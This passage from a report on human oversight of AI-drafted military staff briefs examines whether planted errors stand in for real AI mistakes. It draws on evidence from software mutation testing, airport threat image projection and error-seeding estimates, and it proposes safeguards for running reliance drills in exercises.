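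The physician trial is closer to military staff work, because the doctors read written advice and could ignore it, check it or use it. But each case included the symptoms and test results a doctor needed to reach a diagnosis without the advice. Even an experienced staff officer can't work out a tank company's position from general knowledge. The skill that protected some doctors from wrong advice would therefore help an officer spot an implausible paragraph on doctrine, but would hardly help with a false grid reference.

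## Whether planted errors stand in for real ones

Researchers designed the wrong diagnoses and aircraft labels in the experiments above, but a headquarters needs to know how its officers handle the mistakes an AI makes on its own. Those may be harder to notice. An experimenter who swaps two digits in a grid reference changes one fact and whatever depends directly on it. A language model that relies on an outdated patrol report may put the tank company in the wrong place and then base the crossing site, the fire plan and the position of the reserve on that location, which makes the whole brief internally consistent. Planted errors can also be too hard to notice, because an experimenter who wants subtlety may write something no model would produce. Models also change, so by the time officers read an error that was typical last year, models may no longer make it.

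### The errors that models make now

As described earlier, models writing open-ended briefs mostly err by leaving things out. Such omissions can look very different from planted errors. In one example from Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, the planning documents named seven partner governments in a table. The AI's brief cited that table three times but wrote only "willing regional partners". The phrase isn't false, but a staff couldn't plan from it.

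The models' wrong moves were often in the list of known facts, where they made 44 percent of the mistakes that the scoring rules looked for, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. An experimenter who wants a realistic false statement could therefore change "one unconfirmed report places a tank company at the western site" to "a tank company is at the western site." That is probably closer to the errors models make than a swapped digit is.

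Tasks with tight constraints produce different errors. In *PlanningBench* (2026), wrong calculations or assignments made up 61 to 84 percent of failures on scheduling and allocation problems, depending on the model. A false fuel total is therefore a fair stand-in for the mistakes an AI makes in a movement table, but a poor one for those it makes in mission analysis.

The mix of errors also depends on the model. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026), an audit of translations from Pali, found that omission was the most common major error, but 48 of the 52 cases came from Grok 4.3. Gemini 3.1 Pro's most common major error was confusing who did what. Errors copied from one tool may therefore be a poor guide to the errors another tool makes.

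Some natural errors look just like planted ones. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) gives the example of a Claude summary that named Cohen's kappa as a paper's measure of agreement, when the paper had used Krippendorff's alpha. Claude replaced one technical term with a similar one, which is the kind of edit an experimenter would make to plant an error.

Natural errors may also come in clumps. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, had 19 models make 20 successive edits to work documents from 52 fields. Every second edit reversed the one before, so a perfect model would have restored the original each time. The three best models, which newer ones have since replaced, damaged an average of 25 percent of the content. About 80 percent of the damage across models came from occasional large failures, in which a single pair of edits lowered the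 score by at least ten points out of 100. An officer using such a tool might see several sound drafts and then one with a dozen linked faults, whereas the worked design in this report puts at most one error in each product.

The same experiment shows how quickly a set of planted errors can become outdated. The weaker models mainly deleted content, while the stronger ones mainly kept it but introduced mistakes. The score after 20 edits rose from 14.7 for GPT-4o to 71.5 for GPT-5.4, released 16 months later. Errors modelled on GPT-4o's editing would include too many missing paragraphs and too few altered ones to represent a stronger model's mistakes. Before writing any errors, an experimenter should sort the mistakes in a few dozen recent drafts from the tool under study by type, and repeat this whenever the model changes.

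### Planted and real errors compared

Software testers have studied this question longest. They plant faults in a program to see whether their tests detect them, often using a tool that makes small changes by rule, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus. Andrews, Briand and Labiche compared these machine-made faults with 38 real ones in a European Space Agency program in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (2005). Tests detected both kinds at similar rates. Seven other programs contained faults that engineers had written by hand and tried to make realistic, and these were harder to detect than the machine-made ones. Andrews and colleagues conclude that hand-written faults are also harder to detect than real ones, although no program in the study contained both hand-written and real faults.

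In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) studied 357 real faults from five large programs. For 73 percent of them, tests that could detect certain machine-made faults also detected the real one. Another 10 percent would have needed new or stronger rules for making faults, and 17 percent had no machine-made counterpart. Sets of tests that caught more machine-made faults also tended to catch more real ones. But a study by Patterson and colleagues, mentioned in *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018), concluded that machine-made faults may be a poor substitute for real ones.

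Real software faults often involve more places in the code than artificial ones. *Efficiently Finding Higher-Order Mutants* (2020) cites two studies on this: more than 70 percent of real faults in one study and 50 percent in the other involved more than two places. The paper suggests combining several small changes into one artificial fault. The equivalent in a brief would be a false location together with a recommendation and a fire plan based on it.

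All of this concerns automated tests, which run a program instead of reading it, so they can't miss an error by skimming or because a line looks plausible. Code review, in which a person reads the program, is closer to what an officer does.

In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) asked 12 AI models to check code describing computer circuits. Each of 42 circuits had one version with a real bug, which a language model had made when writing the code, and one with a planted bug, made by a tool that changed a single operation. Together, the models missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6 percent) and 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8 percent). They wrongly rejected correct versions about equally often in both conditions, so greater suspicion doesn't explain why they missed fewer planted bugs. A test with only planted bugs would have put their miss rate at about a third of the rate for real ones. Mahmud suggests that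 a changed operation stands out, while a language model's own bug sits in code that the model wrote to look right. The study used only 42 bugs of each kind and did not test human reviewers.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors also had to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. These bugs were harder for people to spot than ChatGPT's real ones, and more severe on average. But the comparison included only real bugs that a person had already caught, so it left out the real bugs that were hardest to spot.

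McAleese and colleagues trained models to tell edited code from unedited code, and small models did poorly, which suggests the edits left few traces. An experimenter can run a similar check on a staff brief by mixing edited and original sentences and asking officers who won't take part in the study to pick out the edited ones.

The best evidence about people at work comes from airports. Threat image projection is a system that inserts the X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a real passenger's bag and records whether the security officer notices. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million such insertions, seen by 728 officers over four years. The airport had also sent people through security with real prohibited items, which gave 1,184 covert tests to compare. An officer whose hit rate on planted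 images was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50 percent higher odds of passing a covert test. (An earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues had found a moderate correlation in one set of data and none in another.)

Officers caught planted images more often than they caught real items in covert tests. Buser and colleagues warn against assuming that someone who catches 90 percent of the images would catch 90 percent of actual threats. The covert tests were also staged, so they may differ from a real attack.

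Unnatural-looking images explain some of the gap, but probably not much. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) tested 83 officers on 600 of these images. About one image in six looked artificial, for example because a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Poor alignment made threats easier to spot, but without it the share of planted threats missed at that airport would rise only from 11.7 to 12.8 percent.

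These comparisons do not support any single correction factor. One-word edits were easier to find than a model's own errors, but edits designed to be subtle were harder to find than the real errors already caught. Planted errors seem more useful for ranking officers or tests than for estimating how many real errors will get through. Even a ranking can mislead if the planted errors are all of one type. For example, a checklist that requires officers to recalculate every total would work very well against false fuel figures but would not help them notice a missing minefield.

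No study seems to have directly compared planted and natural errors in AI advice to people. Blanchard and colleagues list how 18 studies introduced the AI's errors, and they list none as using both kinds. An experimenter also can't tell whether planted errors stand in for real ones by inspecting them. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) reports that some artificial faults belonged to the same general class as the real fault they were meant to imitate but were not examples of it, and that the team had no reliable way to measure similarity. The remaining option is to show people both kinds of error and compare how often they catch each.

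### Estimating the errors that remain

Planted errors can also help estimate how many real errors a review has missed. Software engineers call this method error seeding. In a planted-error experiment, researchers can use it to test how thoroughly the experts have checked a supposedly clean brief.

Suppose a colleague adds ten errors to an AI draft before the experts review it. The experts find six of the ten, along with nine real errors. If they find real errors as easily as planted ones, the nine are also 60 percent of the total, so the estimated number of real errors is

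9 × 10/6 = 15

and six are still in the draft. Simon Fraser University's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* gives a larger example, in which testers find 73 of 100 planted faults and 219 real ones. The estimate is 300 real faults, of which 81 remain.

The calculation depends on the assumption that the two kinds are equally easy to find. To relax it, let r be the chance of finding a real error divided by the chance of finding a planted one. With S errors planted, s of them found, and n real errors found, the estimated number of real errors is

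N = n × S / (s × r)

| Ease of finding real errors, relative to planted ones (r) | Share of real errors found | Estimated total | Still in the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 90% | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 60% | 15 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 30% | 30 | 21 |
| 0.25 | 15% | 60 | 51 |

The review gives no information about r, so the same result could come from a nearly clean draft or from one full of errors. Even if r is exactly 1, chance leaves the total uncertain. Six out of ten has a 95 percent interval of 31 to 83 percent, so the total could be from about 11 to 29.

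*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* tested whether planted errors can stand in for real ones, using 17 programs that different people had written to do the same job. The experimenters made 408 versions with one planted error each and measured how long each version ran before it failed. Overall, planted and original errors were about equally hard to find. But errors of the same type varied widely in how hard they were to find, and a planted error occasionally corrected an original one. A planted error could also correct a real one in a brief if the AI had already swapped two digits of a grid reference and the experimenter swapped them back.

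Estimating each type of error separately makes the assumption more plausible. Suppose the experts found four of five planted false statements and two of five planted omissions. They also found nine real errors, of which three were false statements and six were omissions. The estimate is then 3 × 5/4 = 3.75 false statements and 6 × 5/2 = 15 omissions, or about 19 real errors in all. Pooling the two types gives only 15, because omissions, which the experts missed more often, made up a larger share of the real errors than of the planted ones.

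### Replaying real errors

Researchers could instead collect mistakes the AI has actually made and show them to officers in an experiment. The main drawback is the time experts need to find and confirm the errors. If 2 percent of a tool's statements are wrong, collecting 24 errors means checking about 1,200 statements. At three minutes each, that takes one expert 60 hours, or 120 expert hours in total if a second expert checks everything independently.

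Many candidate faults are unusable. Just and colleagues started with 1,179 program changes that developers had marked as bug fixes. After discarding those they couldn't run, reproduce or separate from other changes, they had 357 faults, or 30 percent. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) mentions an attempt to reproduce faults from existing collections, in which only 52 percent could be reproduced.

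Even an error confirmed by a formal test may not be real. Mahmud found that six of 120 supposedly buggy circuits worked correctly and had failed only because of quirks in the simulation. The AI reviewers had rightly accepted these six, which made up half of the bugs they had apparently missed. A few false entries in a collection of real errors can therefore badly distort the results.

A headquarters' file of AI mistakes contains only the ones somebody noticed, and McAleese and colleagues' comparison suggests that these are easy to catch. If they were planted in an experiment, officers would catch most of them, and the headquarters would conclude that its checking was sound. To collect errors for planting, experts should instead check every line of a random sample of drafts. They will still miss some errors, but far fewer than busy staff officers would.

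Secrecy also makes real errors hard to use. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues wrote fictional planning documents because real ones are too sensitive. An error moved from a classified brief into a fictional one needs so much rewriting that it becomes partly a planted error. An experimenter can avoid this by running the current tool many times on the same fictional scenario file and keeping the mistakes it makes. The experimenter has to write the sheet of true facts only once, so each further draft is quicker to check. When the model changes, the experimenter has to collect new errors but can reuse the file and the sheet.

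The two methods work well together, so a study could use mostly planted errors, which are easy to make and match, and add a few replayed ones. If reviewers catch 60 percent of the planted errors and 45 percent of the replayed ones, r is about 0.75, and the estimate in the seeding example rises from 15 to 20. The true r may be lower, since the replayed errors exclude any that the experts never found.

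Experiments that use a fixed brief can't capture failures that arise in conversation, whether the brief's errors are planted or real. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Bean and colleagues in which 1,298 members of the public tried to work out what was wrong with a patient, some with a language model and others with their usual resources. The models alone identified the relevant conditions in 94.9 percent of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5 percent.

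### Reliance drills

Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose using planted errors outside the laboratory, in ordinary work. Organisations would occasionally make an AI's advice worse on purpose and see whether the user follows it. The researchers compare these drills to the fake scam emails companies use to test employees. In their medical example, about one in every thousand AI-drafted emails to patients would contain a small but important mistake. If a doctor tried to send one, the system would block it and flag the doctor as possibly too reliant on AI.

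The case for drills is much the same as the case for concealing planted errors in an experiment, since people who expect a test behave differently. Hunter and colleagues also expect organisations to have their own reasons to run drills. Insurers may charge less to organisations that manage their risks well, business partners may want reassurance, and the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to take account of people's tendency to over-rely on them.

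Hunter and colleagues discuss several objections themselves. A false output could cause real harm if nobody stops it in time. Employees may become anxious if they could be tricked at any moment. They may also start rejecting good advice, or switch to AI tools that the organisation doesn't monitor. Hunter and colleagues propose debriefing people after every drill, watching morale, and starting with a simple warning before requiring any training.

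Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following AI advice on a problem that the person would have solved better alone. Failing a drill with a planted error shows only that the person followed bad advice. An officer who misses a false grid reference might also have misread the patrol report without any AI, so researchers can't class the failure as over-reliance unless they know how that officer performs unaided.

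A few drills also provide very little information about an individual, though results for a whole staff are much more dependable. Buser and colleagues found that it took about 100 planted images per officer to sort security officers even loosely into better and worse performers. They recommend a stricter standard when the score has consequences for the person, and meeting it took 159 to 324 images, depending on the period. A staff officer who met one planted error a week would need about two years to reach 100. The exact number would differ for staff work, but a warning or a compulsory course after one missed error would mostly punish people for bad luck.

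It is also unknown whether drills make people more careful. Hunter and colleagues outline a trial with about 150 medical students to test this, but report no results. Evidence from airports is somewhat encouraging, since officers' hit rates on planted images rose over the four years that Buser and colleagues studied. This may be because the officers became more skilled or because they learned to recognise the images.

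Hunter and colleagues say that in the armed forces, drills for people who detect and respond to hostile activity must take place in a dedicated training environment, never in real operations. To regain some realism, they suggest running the drills for long periods, so that operators have to stay alert as they would on duty. Keeping drills out of real operations is the right rule for headquarters too, because a false line in a staff brief can spread before anyone questions it.

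### Safeguards in exercises and headquarters

The software guide SWEBOK, as quoted by Simon Fraser University, warns that "Inserting faults into software involves the obvious risk of leaving them there". An exercise needs four safeguards against leaving planted errors in the system.

**A register of plants.** McAleese and colleagues had contractors write an explanation of every bug as they inserted it. An exercise register should record enough for a stranger to find and reverse each error. An entry might look like this:

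| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| False text | Enemy tank company at 472 816 |
| True text | Enemy tank company at 427 816 |
| Proof | Latest patrol report in the exercise file |
| Recipients | Three planners, from 0900 |
| Disclosure deadline | 1100, before the orders meeting |
| Copies corrected | Brief, sketch map, fire plan |

The entry stays open until someone has corrected every copy. At the end of the exercise, the number of errors withdrawn must equal the number planted, and a search of the shared folders for "472 816" should find nothing outside the register.

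A named controller from outside the staff under test holds the register, knows what else the headquarters is doing and can stop the drill at once. A deputy takes over when the controller sleeps. Hunter and colleagues suggest that a manager secretly choose the timing so that drills don't coincide with an emergency, and that some users have the right to suspend drills. In a headquarters, the duty officer should be able to suspend them without giving a reason.

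The controller also needs a rule for answering queries. Buser and colleagues note that security officers may wrongly assume a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no planted image. An officer in the drill who queries a line may likewise take it to be true if the controller says it wasn't planted. Every query should therefore go through the normal check, whether or not the line was planted.

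At the airport, the system tells an officer immediately if a flagged item was planted, and the officer then examines the bag again without that item. A headquarters can wait longer if it wants to see whether the error reaches the final order, but it has to disclose the error before anyone could act on it in a way that can't be undone. If the drill stops early, it discloses the error then. After disclosure, recipients get a corrected brief and review it afresh, because the planted error may have distracted them from a real one.

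The exercise should run on separate accounts and storage, with no connection to the maps, messages or databases that the headquarters uses for operations. Fictional place and unit names help if a page gets out anyway. Software can block officers from forwarding a planted brief, as in Hunter and colleagues' email example, but it can't stop someone from copying a grid reference onto a notepad or mentioning it on the phone. The false report about a Chinese ship, described at the start, shows how far an error can spread once people start planning around it.

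Planted errors also need replacing regularly. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, at least 10 percent of the threat images were new each year. *Covert Testing*, a page on US airport security, describes testers who design harder tests once officers consistently discover the old ones. If a headquarters announces the programme, keeps the timing secret and changes the errors with every update of the AI tool, its officers are more likely to learn to check the tool's output than to memorise the planted errors.
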